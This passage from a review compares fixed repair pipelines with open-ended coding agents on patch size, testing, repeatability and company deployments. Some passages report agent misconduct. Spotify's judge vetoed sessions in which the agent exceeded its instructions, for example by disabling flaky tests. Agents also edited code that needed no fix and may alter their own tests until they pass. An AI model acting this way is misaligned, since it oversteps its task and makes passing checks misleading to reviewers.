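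These results weaken the argument against open-ended agents based on patch length. They also suggest that code left over from exploring and debugging, one cause of the long patches in the 2024 systems, has become less important. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from exploring or debugging steps, and temporary scripts almost never remained in the final patch. The models and the scaffold have both changed since 2024, so it isn't clear which caused the change.

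### What the hidden tests miss

The comparison with developers depends on how strict the tests are. 33% of the developers' own code units were unnecessary for passing the hidden tests, but much of that code handles cases the tests don't cover.

To check this, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that ran the changed code with and without each apparently unneeded unit. They compared the results with those from the developer's version. If keeping the unit made the program behave like the developer's version, they changed the unit's classification to "needed".

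| What makes a code unit needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail, or the unit matches the developer's behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail, or the unit changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Agents lead by 2.3 percentage points under the first standard and trail by 4.5 under the second. The second standard favours developers, since their own patches define the correct behaviour and a different but sensible choice counts against the agent. The third favours agents too much, because it accepts any change in behaviour, even one nobody requested. The scores support the claim that most of the agents' code isn't unnecessary, but they don't show whether agents or developers write tidier code.

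If the hidden tests don't need a third of the developers' code units, a pipeline's short patch can pass while leaving out much of what a developer would write. Necessity precision would not detect the omission, because it measures only excess code. A successful patch with a single unit always scores 1, even if it handles only the case in the test. Half the developers' patches had a single code unit, and the share is probably much higher among Agentless's short patches. Agentless could therefore score well on this measure because of the incompleteness that its hard-task averages suggest.

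### One model in several agents

The scaffold had little effect on how much unneeded code a model wrote, at least among the scaffolds that Goel and colleagues tried. They compared each model's patches from Copilot CLI with its patches from another program, using only tasks that it had solved in both:

| Benchmark | Models | Other program | Score there | Score in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
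| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5 | Copilot coding agent | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5 | VS Code agent mode | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three models | Claude Code | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| DeepSWE | Three Claude models | Claude Code | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| DeepSWE | Six GPT models | Codex CLI | 0.787 | 0.794 |

The paper's text gives the Codex difference as +0.006 instead of the −0.007 that these scores imply, but the difference is tiny either way. The largest change for any single model on Verified was 0.016, for GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. The gap between the best and worst models in Copilot CLI was 0.181, more than eleven times as large.

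All five programs appear to be open-ended agents rather than fixed pipelines like Agentless. *Harness Engineering* found an ordinary action loop in Claude Code and Codex. The other three are Copilot products, and Goel and colleagues describe their Copilot CLI runs as sequences of actions and observations in which the model may explore, edit, test or revise at any point. OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, which were planned for the study but left out, are also open-ended.

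The near-identical scores show that moving a model from one agent loop to another barely changes how much unneeded code it writes. They can't show what would happen if people set the steps in advance. The three Copilot products may also share prompts or tools, which would make their similar scores less surprising.

Luo and colleagues associate long patches with repeated refinement and broad context, both of which are common in agents. But in Goel and colleagues' sample, 83% of the unneeded code came from steps in which the model wrote its fix, and only 11% from steps in which it revised one. Code from revisions was slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix (29% compared with 25%). This evidence about pipelines is indirect, but if most unneeded code comes from the first attempt, a pipeline that asks the same model for a single fix may produce much of it too.

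Researchers could test this without changing the method much. Undoing units and rerunning tests requires only the final patch, so they could run a 2026 model in Agentless and in an agent, then grade the patches on tasks that both solved. They would have to report patches with several units separately, to avoid rewarding Agentless for single-unit patches. On patches with several units, developers scored 0.729 and the agents in Copilot CLI about 0.75. Researchers would also need a measure of missing behaviour, such as scripts that look for cases the developer's version handles but the system's patch does not.

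### Shortening a patch after the repair

People can add a clean-up step to either design to shorten long patches before submission. Luo and colleagues report that asking for brevity in the original prompt does little. They instead trained a small model, RECAP, to shorten finished patches. Its 5,540 training examples include developers' fixes that another model had padded with needless helpers, comments and special cases so that RECAP could learn to remove them.

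Across four repair systems, RECAP reduced the patches' average excess length over the developers' patches from 242% to 4%. The number of resolved tasks stayed the same or rose, by up to 42. The other methods that Luo and colleagues tried, including prompts for shorter patches, lost between 49 and 217 resolved tasks. But many of the examples RECAP learned to imitate were developers' patches from SWE-bench, which don't include the developers' tests. RECAP may therefore remove tests that a maintainer would have wanted, and this would look like an improvement if only length were compared.

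Goel and colleagues tried two methods that need no special training. In the first, a model had to justify every block of its finished patch and delete any it couldn't. In the second, a program undid each code unit and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

| Method | Unneeded code units found | Deletions that were correct | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
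| The model reviews its patch | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| A program deletes what the tests don't need | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The automatic method found more code to delete but did more damage, breaking about one patch in nine. Most of its wrong deletions removed code for behaviour that neither set of tests covered. The program could apply the method to only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, mainly because many runs left no separate test command to repeat. A fixed clean-up step can shorten an agent's patch, but without good tests it can also make a complete repair incomplete.

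## Evidence on testing and repeatability

A repair system's own checks are its only evidence that a patch works. A fixed pipeline can make those checks compulsory, while an open-ended agent leaves them to the model. Ceka and colleagues studied how systems handled these checks in practice, using recorded runs of the five systems whose patches they compared.

### Compulsory reproducers

Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI wrote code to reproduce the bug for every task or nearly every task, because their developers had built that step into the program. (The original AutoCodeRover ran no tests, so these runs presumably came from a later version.) SWE-agent and OpenHands did so for fewer than 80% of tasks, except when OpenHands used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The counting method favored these two open-ended agents because it included any new Python file they ran, whether or not it showed the bug.

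A reproduction test is useful only if it makes the bug appear. In the two systems that Ceka and colleagues checked, Agentless and SWE-agent, the tests did this on only 41% to 57% of tasks. Requiring a system to write a reproduction test therefore does not guarantee that the test will reproduce the bug.

They then tried to improve Agentless's reproducers on 50 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, mostly produced new kinds of error, and the success rate fell from 46% to about 42%. Telling the model where the bug probably was helped a little, raising the number of working tests from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. The number rose from 1 to 30 out of 30 on one SymPy task but fell from 17 to 9 on a Django task. For eleven tasks, no combination of temperature and sample size worked, which the researchers attribute to vague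 issue descriptions. An open-ended agent that has already searched the code has the bug's likely location in its history when it writes a test, but a pipeline has it only if people put localization first and pass the result on.

### Overfitting to a system's own test

An overfitting patch passes the system's own reproducer but fails the hidden tests, either because the bug remains or because the patch broke something else. Ceka and colleagues found such patches on 4% to 5% of tasks for Agentless and 17% to 26% for SWE-agent. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same definition but give SWE-agent's range as 18% to 30%, without explaining the difference. They conclude that structured validation is more reliable.

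The figures don't establish this, because the rate counts all tasks with a patch, including those where the patch failed its own reproducer. It is the product of two quantities:

overfitting rate = P(patch passes its reproducer) × P(patch is wrong, given that it passes)

Someone deciding whether to trust a passing test needs to know what share of passing patches are wrong. Suppose Agentless's patches pass their reproducers on 10 of 100 tasks and 5 of those patches are wrong, while SWE-agent's pass on 60 and 20 are wrong. Agentless has the lower overfitting rate, 5% of all tasks against 20%, but half of its passing patches are wrong, compared with a third of SWE-agent's.

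Those counts are invented, but Ceka and colleagues do report that Agentless's patches pass their own reproducers less often than SWE-agent's do. Agentless's advantage among passing patches must therefore be smaller than it appears from the raw rates. At the midpoints of the first pair of ranges (4.5% and 21.5%), the advantage disappears if Agentless's patches pass about a fifth as often as SWE-agent's. The extremes of all the published ranges put this break-even ratio between about 13% and 29%.

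It makes sense that Agentless passes less often. When Xia and colleagues tested its reproducers on the developers' fixes, more than half rejected a correct patch. Unlike Agentless, SWE-agent can also keep editing its patch until the test passes, or change the test. A wrong patch that fails its reproducer doesn't count as overfitting, but Agentless may still submit it. The low rate does mean that an Agentless user will less often see a bad patch with a passing test.

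### When the test is valid but too narrow

A reproducer can correctly detect a bug and still lead to a partial repair. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced mini-swe-agent's reproduction step with each of three specialised test generators in turn, and ran GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The unmodified agent resolved 74 bugs and the three variants resolved 71, 71 and 73, even though one generator produced a valid test for 70 of the bugs. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that better reproducers alone lead to better patches.

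In django-13512, one of the failures, Django's admin pages display Chinese text in a data field as escape codes, both in the editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed only the form, saw the test pass and submitted. Agentless could make the same mistake, since it prefers candidate patches that pass the reproduction test.

Guo and colleagues responded by building SWE-Doctor, a staged agent. It lists the separate requirements in an issue, writes a test for each, runs the tests under a debugger, and gives the resulting notes to mini-swe-agent, which writes the patch. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of the Verified bugs, compared with 73.7% for mini-swe-agent alone, and 59.4% of a harder set from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 50.5%. It cost $0.43 per issue on Verified, compared with $0.23 for mini-swe-agent alone. In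 a smaller trial on 50 Pro tasks, SWE-Doctor resolved four or five fewer tasks when tests from any of the three generators replaced its own. These results favour adding structure around a current agent, provided the structure gives the agent information beyond a test to pass.

### Choosing regression tests

Systems with fixed steps differ widely in which regression tests they run. Ceka and colleagues counted a test file as relevant if it contained at least one of the pass-to-pass tests that SWE-bench uses for grading.

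| System | Tasks with any existing tests run | Cases with relevant tests run | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | Nearly all | 100% | Runs all of them |
| Agentless | Nearly all | 45% | A model filters the list |
| MASAI | Over 85% | 4% | No separate step |

AutoCodeRover gets a perfect score because it runs every existing test, which may be slow in a large project. MASAI runs existing tests together with its reproducer, but the ones it picks are nearly always irrelevant. A preset testing step can therefore be nearly useless if it runs the wrong tests. SWE-agent and OpenHands ran existing tests less often than these three, usually while editing or afterwards.

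Systems resolved tasks more often when they ran relevant tests than when they ran only irrelevant ones. This correlation may not be causal, because a bug whose tests are easy to find may also be easier to fix. The measure also records only whether a system ran the tests, not whether its patch passed them.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar association in current open-ended agents. It ran three models in three scaffolds and compared runs of similar length in the same scaffold and programming language. For all three models, runs that tested after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant loss when they forbade agents to run code at all. Both findings can hold, because a model may be more likely to run a final test when the repair has gone well. The tasks also differed, and tests may matter more on the longer ones in Pro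 than on the short bug fixes in Verified.

### How failed runs differ from successful ones

Early studies of trajectories found that failed runs were longer and more repetitive. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, read 120 runs of OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent, an agent for Java bugs that used GPT-3.5. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 rounds, and its failed runs averaged 40, the maximum allowed. Some of that gap arises because a run stops when it succeeds and otherwise continues until the program ends it. AutoCodeRover, which applied a patch without testing it, averaged about six rounds in both successful and failed runs.

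Failed runs repeated the previous action more often than successful ones (11.3% of the time against 5.3% in RepairAgent) and more often took an action that didn't match the model's stated reasoning. In one RepairAgent run, the model's stated aim was to refine a plausible fix, but it submitted an empty one. That run had the correct patch at round 6 but continued until round 38. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote several fixes in a row without testing any, which RepairAgent's program did not allow. The sample had only about ten successes per system, so the percentages are rough.

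Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, used full benchmark runs. These are their figures for Verified, counting each thought, action and result as a step:

| System and model | Mean steps, solved | Mean steps, failed | Standard deviation, solved | Standard deviation, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 152 | 180 | 56 | 59 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 99 | 40 | 81 |
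| Prometheus, Devstral Medium | 147 | 221 | 74 | 134 |

Prometheus has fixed stages, yet its runs varied most in length. The scaffolds used different models, so the table can't rank them, but this is another case in which an operator who knew the stages in advance could predict little about the length of a run. Between 59% and 67% of the failed patches on Verified changed every file that the developer had changed, so most failures came after the system had found the right files.

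In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run still used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. A limit on output tokens would catch some failures, but it would miss runs in which the model misreads the issue, quickly writes the wrong fix and stops.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A system that fails a task today may solve it tomorrow, and researchers measure this by running it repeatedly. One measure, written pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. Another, written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If a system solved a task in *c* of *m* recorded runs, the estimates for that task are

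pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, the chance of at least one success is 78% and the chance of two is 22%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. The first two rows of the table are the hypothetical systems described earlier, which both average 50%. The other rows are real open-ended agents from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran each configuration ten times on all 500 Verified tasks.

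| System | Average run | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

A user who can reliably pick the correct patch out of five would prefer the second system. Both systems would do equally well on average for a user who runs the tool once and merges the result, but only the first would let that user learn which kinds of task to trust it with.

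Across twelve configurations, single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gain of two points takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding differences in the hardware and software were enough to change a token, and each token influences everything after it. In two such runs on django-9296, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and eventually put its new method in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

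An open-ended agent's total score can be very repeatable even when its results on individual tasks vary, because the gains and losses cancel out. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports scores between 79.6% and 80.6% over five runs of an extended SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model's overall quality score barely changed over five runs (67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9), although 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

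Newer models still give inconsistent results when they repeat a task, though less so than if success were purely random. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests agents in sessions with a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 63% of single attempts and solved 52% of tasks on both of two attempts. If every attempt had an independent 63% chance of success, it would have solved only 40% of tasks both times. GLM-5.2 beat GLM-5.1 by three percentage points on single attempts (55% to 52%) and by seven on tasks solved both times (42% to 35%). Single-attempt scores would therefore understate the improvement for anyone who needs the tool to work every time.

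### Wrong in the same way five times

Consistency is desirable only when the system is right. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran mini-swe-agent with four models on 50 Verified tasks, five times each. The fourth column below shows resolved runs as a share of the runs that submitted a patch.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs resolved | Submitted patches that were correct | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
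|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

A team that monitored only whether the agent finished would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, even though Gemini's patches were much more likely to be correct. Mehta describes Gemini's missing patches as honest abstention, but Gemini had probably got stuck on those tasks, since a simple detector of repeated commands flagged every one of them.

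On most tasks, the five runs either all succeeded or all failed. Mehta attributes the repeated failures to the model misreading the issue the same way each time, and reports that the five wrong patches resemble one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks do. This comparison is weak evidence, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file and use the same names. The tests may also be at fault. On 8 of the 50 tasks, no model succeeded. The most common flaw in OpenAI's audit was a test that requires a detail missing from the issue, and such a test would fail all five patches even if they were plausible.

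Prompting GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing did not fix the problem. In Mehta's experiment, the prompt changed the resolve rate from 44.4% to 44.0% and lengthened the average run from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. The number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for more tests hardly changes the number of tasks resolved.

In another experiment, Mehta applied the developers' fix before the agent started, so there was nothing left to repair. The models still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs. A fixed pipeline could guard against this with a rule that stops the repair when no reproducer fails on the current code. Agentless has no such rule and submits a patch even without a reproducer. But the rule would make a pipeline skip many real bugs if its reproducers were like those in the Ceka traces, which failed to trigger the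 bug on roughly half of the tasks.

### Whether fixed workflows are more stable

Li and colleagues claim that PatchPilot, whose program controls the order of steps, is more stable than OpenHands. They base this on three runs of each system with GPT-4o on 45 Lite tasks, drawn at random from the 102 that both systems had resolved before.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
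| PatchPilot, tasks resolved | 30 | 32 | 35 | 2.52 |
| OpenHands, tasks resolved | 15 | 20 | 21 | 3.21 |
| PatchPilot, total cost | $8.72 | $14.81 | $14.42 | $3.41 |
| OpenHands, total cost | $32.78 | $33.31 | $34.97 | $1.14 |

PatchPilot clearly resolved more of these tasks and cost less, but the evidence that it is more stable is very weak. If the two systems were equally stable and their totals followed a normal distribution, about 38% of such experiments would still show a stability advantage for PatchPilot at least this large. If OpenHands had resolved 17 tasks in its first run instead of 15, it would have had the lower standard deviation. PatchPilot's cost varied more than OpenHands's, perhaps because its refinement loop stops as soon as a patch passes every check.

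The experiment also does not show whether each system resolved the same tasks in every run, which is what someone who needs a repeatable tool has to know. Li and colleagues report only how many tasks each system resolved per run. Given those counts, PatchPilot could have resolved anywhere from 7 to 30 of the 45 tasks all three times, and OpenHands anywhere from 0 to 15.

A low standard deviation can also come from a system that never works. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), where agents must improve qualities of working code such as speed, mini-swe-agent with GPT-4.1 scored zero in all five runs.

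The SWE-Doctor study provides better evidence, although it compares a staged agent with open-ended ones and includes no fixed pipeline. Guo and colleagues ran SWE-Doctor, mini-swe-agent and live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools as it works, five times each. SWE-Doctor solved 70% of the tasks at least once and 40% all five times, the latter 16 points higher than either of the other agents. The standard deviations of the total scores were much closer, at 2.0 points for SWE-Doctor, 2.2 for mini-swe-agent and 3.4 for live-SWE-agent, so comparing totals alone would have missed most of the difference in repeatability.

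SWE-Doctor also solves more tasks on average, and a stronger system will usually have more tasks it solves every time. The 16-point difference therefore reflects both greater ability and any consistency the stages add. SWE-Doctor's last stage is mini-swe-agent, which still chooses its own actions, so the result suggests that better information before the repair can make an agent more dependable, but it doesn't show that taking away the model's choices would do the same.

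No published experiment appears to have compared how often a fixed pipeline such as Agentless and an open-ended agent solve each task when both are run repeatedly on the same tasks with the same model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested only open-ended agents, but their account of how runs diverge gives some reason to expect a pipeline's results to vary less. Agentless passes file names and locations from one call to the next but discards the model's wording, so two runs that reason differently but choose the same file continue from the same information. The vote among forty candidate patches should also reduce chance variation. But a run that omits the right file will still fail, however consistent the other steps are.

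An experiment would also have to give the fixed pipeline and the open-ended agent the same number of attempts, because generating forty candidates and voting on them could make the agent's results more consistent too.

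## Reports from companies and public repositories

Companies have had to choose a design without a controlled comparison of the options. Airbnb, Stripe, Spotify and Google have each described a system they ran on their own code, and these systems range from a fixed pipeline to an open-ended agent.

### Airbnb: one conversion, 3,500 files

In 2024, Airbnb built a fixed pipeline to convert nearly 3,500 test files from Enzyme, an ageing tool for testing React web pages, to its replacement, React Testing Library. Deleting the old tests would have left large gaps in the company's test coverage. Covey-Brandt describes how the pipeline worked in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*.

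Every file goes through the same steps: convert it, fix its failing tests, fix its style and type errors, and mark it complete. A program checks the file after each step. If the check fails, the program sends the model the errors and the latest version of the file, and repeats this until the file passes or the program reaches its retry limit. The model decides only how to rewrite the file.

Repeating a step worked better than rewording the prompt, and most files of simple to medium complexity passed within ten attempts. Harder files needed more context. Prompts eventually grew to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens and drew on up to 50 related files. Choosing the right files mattered more than the prompt's wording.

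The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then took five to ten files that failed for the same reason, changed the prompts or scripts until those files passed, and reran everything that was left. Repeating this for four days raised the total to 97%. Some of the remaining files had failed 50 to 100 times, so engineers finished them by hand in another week. The project took six weeks. Airbnb had estimated that doing it all by hand would take a year and a half of engineering time.

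The gain from 75% to 97% came from people revising the pipeline. That effort is worthwhile when one correction fixes dozens of similar files, but a correction for a one-off bug would help only with that bug. A converted test can also pass the checks by testing less than the original did. Covey-Brandt reports that the new tests kept the original intent and overall coverage, but gives no figures.

### Stripe: agent loops between fixed steps

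Stripe, a payments company, uses agents called minions for requests that arrive one at a time. An engineer usually starts a minion from a Slack discussion. Others start from a button on a ticket about a flaky test, which is a test that sometimes fails even though the code has not changed.

Stripe's *Minions* explains that the company built its own scaffold partly because ordinary coding agents are designed for use with a person watching. Minions work unattended in a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines, which relies on in-house libraries that were not in any public model's training data.

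Each run follows a "blueprint", a program in which every step is either ordinary code or an agent loop. The model has wide freedom in steps such as "Implement task", while other steps, such as running the linters and pushing the finished branch, don't use a model. A minion is therefore a staged agent. Stripe argues that using plain code for predictable decisions saves tokens and gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Stripe also gives minions only a small selection of its nearly 500 internal tools.

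After a minion pushes its changes, Stripe's continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests submitted code, runs the relevant tests from a collection of over three million. If a test fails and has no automatic fix, the minion gets one more attempt. After the second CI run, the branch goes to an engineer whatever the result. Stripe believes further rounds would bring diminishing returns, but publishes no data on this.

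In the second of its two posts, in February 2026, Stripe reported merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that were reviewed by people but contained no human-written code. It doesn't report how many attempts its minions made to produce them. If they made 1,500 a week, this would be an excellent result, but if they made 10,000, engineers would be discarding most of the work. Engineers look at the code before they open a pull request, so they can discard bad attempts that are never counted.

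### Spotify: an open-ended agent with compulsory checks

Spotify tried several designs on the same kind of work. Its Fleet Management system applies a change to thousands of software components at once, and has produced about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. The system originally relied on ordinary scripts, which worked well for simple edits but had to handle a growing number of exceptions. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a script for updating Java dependencies that grew to over 20,000 lines.

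In February 2025, engineers began replacing the scripts with a model that follows a written prompt. They did not change the rest of the system, including how it selects repositories, opens pull requests and gets them reviewed.

Spotify first tried the open-source agents Goose and Aider, but they did not reliably produce mergeable changes across thousands of repositories, according to its series of posts *Background Coding Agents* (2025). Spotify then wrote a more constrained loop. The user listed the relevant files, and the model edited them for up to ten turns, receiving the build results after each one. This worked for changes to a line or a setting. When changing a method meant updating all the code that called it, the loop often ran out of turns, and the model sometimes stopped following the original task as its context filled up. Users also had trouble choosing files, since a long list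 was too much for the model to handle and a short one left out code it needed.

Spotify moved from its in-house loop to Claude Code, an open-ended agent, and had used it for about 50 migrations by November 2025. The prompts had to change because the in-house loop did best with strict step-by-step instructions, whereas Claude Code did better when the prompt described the desired result and let the model work out how to reach it. Sonar had a similar experience when it shortened its agent's prompt.

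The agent could edit files, run a checking tool, and use some Git commands and a short list of shell commands, but it had no dedicated tools for searching code or documentation. Spotify limited the agent's tools because it believed each extra one adds another source of unpredictability.

Before Spotify's agent can open a pull request, a hook automatically runs the repository's formatting, build and test checks, all of which must pass. A second model then judges the change against the original prompt. Spotify reports that this judge vetoed about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring code or disabling flaky tests. The agent corrected itself in half of these cases, so about one session in eight stayed blocked. Spotify had not evaluated the judge, so it is unclear how many of the vetoes were right.

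By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests, and Spotify reported time savings of 60% to 90% on migrations. Spotify had more trouble with a later project to move about 1,800 data pipelines, written in three frameworks, to new versions of two datasets. Code in one framework, Scio, varied so much between teams that engineers could not write a prompt to cover it, so they stopped trying to automate that part. The agent produced 240 pull requests for the other two frameworks, but those repositories rarely had unit tests, so it could not check its work and the owners had to test the changes by hand.

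Spotify estimates that this project saved ten engineering weeks. That is also its estimate for doing the entire migration by hand, including the Scio part, so the actual saving was probably smaller.

### Google: filters around an open-ended agent

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested an open-ended agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker. Passerine has five commands, which read a file, search the code, edit, run tests and finish. Its developers left out separate stages for localization, editing and testing, citing the success of SWE-agent and similar systems. They ran it 20 times on each bug with Gemini 1.5 Pro, with up to 25 steps per run.

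| Source of the bug report | Bugs | At least one patch passed the bug's tests | At least one patch matched the developers' fix in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Tools that detect memory errors, data races and similar faults | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds tests that depend on the order they run in | 50 | 68% | 24% |

These figures show what a system can achieve in 20 attempts, but somebody would still have to find the good patch among them. The last row also shows how a weak test can overstate a system's performance, because a patch passed if it fixed the one failing test order in the report, even if other orders still failed.

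Passerine adapted its approach to the bug report. Reports filed by tools usually explain how to reproduce the bug, and the agent often began by running the test. Reports written by people rarely include this, so it began by searching. But adapting didn't make up for the missing information. In failed runs, Passerine had edited the right file 53.8% of the time for bugs reported by tools, compared with 3.5% for bugs reported by people.

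Google's bugs also look harder than those in SWE-bench. Only 18% of a broader sample of Google's bug descriptions contained two or more terms that were likely names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. About 60% of the Google developers' fixes were at least 100 lines long. Agentless did relatively poorly on issues without such clues, so Google's bugs would probably be hard for a simple pipeline too.

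Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, then added fixed filters before and after Google's agent so that reviewers would waste less time on bad patches. Before a repair, a model reads the bug report and estimates how likely the agent is to succeed, and the program skips the bug if the estimate is too low. After a repair, the program runs regression tests. One model call then describes what a correct fix should do, and another judges the patch against that description.

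On 174 human-reported bugs, a single run with Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 11% of the time. The first filter kept 39 bugs and raised the success rate to about 21%. The strictest combination of both filters raised it to 53% but left only 12 bugs. Since the agent had fixed about 47 of the 174 at least once in 20 attempts, this combination withheld good patches for at least 35 bugs.

Google also tried the second kind of filter in a live deployment, on crashes caused by code that used a missing value. At its strictest, the filter raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. The program made up to five attempts per bug, then chose one patch by majority vote, much as Agentless does. Google therefore let the agent work freely during the repair but used a fixed procedure to decide what to attempt and what to submit.

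### Which tasks went with which design

| Company | Task | What people fixed | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | The same conversion in every file | All steps, checks and retry limits | The new text of each file |
| Stripe | Varied requests from engineers | The order of stages, linting, at most two CI rounds | Actions within the agent stages |
| Spotify | Migrations across many repositories | The tools and the final checks | The steps leading up to those checks |
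| Google | Individual bugs | The commands, the step limit and later the filters | The order of all the repair steps |

Airbnb could set every step in advance because each file needed the same treatment. Similarly, some Stripe teams write special blueprints for particular migrations instead of using the general one. But uniform code also helps open-ended agents. Spotify's agent could not handle the varied Scio pipelines, and Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, from June 2026, reports measurably worse results from agents in its more fragmented codebases. Uniformity is therefore a reason to consider a fixed pipeline, but it doesn't mean an agent would do badly.

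The designs differ more clearly in the number of files they edit. Airbnb's pipeline changed one file at a time, even when it read dozens of others. Spotify's constrained loop failed when a change in one file required changes in others, and the company switched to an agent that could manage its own list of steps.

Automatic tests mattered in all four cases, so their availability has more to do with how much people must check afterwards than with which design to use. Stripe and Spotify could leave an agent unattended because their programs ran checks that the model couldn't skip. Where Spotify had no tests, its engineers had to do the checking themselves.

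These associations are weaker than they look. Airbnb built its pipeline in 2024, when models were worse at long tasks, and might choose differently today. None of the companies published success rates for two designs on the same tasks, and Spotify said in 2025 that it was "flying mostly by intuition" when it chose prompts and models. Companies are also more likely to write about projects that worked, and Spotify has a commercial interest because it now sells its migration system. Google's papers give the most information about failures because they report how many bugs the agent could not fix.

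### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Public repositories offer far more data, and failures stay visible. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests written by five products (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Most follow-up studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, created up to July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

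*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71% of this smaller set. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Merge rates also differed widely between products, but the gaps depend heavily on which pull requests researchers count. The last column below uses counts from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which included only closed pull requests with human comments, from projects with at least 500 stars.

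| Product | Merged, smaller AIDev set | Merged, closed and with human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 12, and Cursor catches up with Codex. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which uses different filters, reports 68.0% for Copilot.

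One reason is that the products submit pull requests in different ways. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which opens the pull request under its own account, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the user's account, and the user may discard a poor attempt before anyone else sees it. A high merge rate can therefore reflect the user's judgement as well as the quality of the code.

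The same study found that only 8.3% of the repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five products, so comparing Codex with Copilot mostly means comparing different projects, with different maintainers, users and tasks, as well as different models. Task type alone doesn't explain the gap in merge rates, since even among bug fixes, projects merged 82% of Codex's pull requests and 42% of Copilot's. The remaining causes can't be separated using AIDev, which also contains no fixed pipelines to compare with the agents.

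A fairer comparison holds the people and projects constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one such study, by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human ones by the same authors.

**Reasons for rejection.** Most rejections don't clearly show that the agent wrote bad code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 and found these main reasons:

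- 38% had received no meaningful attention from a person.
- 23% duplicated other work.
- 17% failed the project's automated builds or tests.
- 5% were incorrect or incomplete in some other way.

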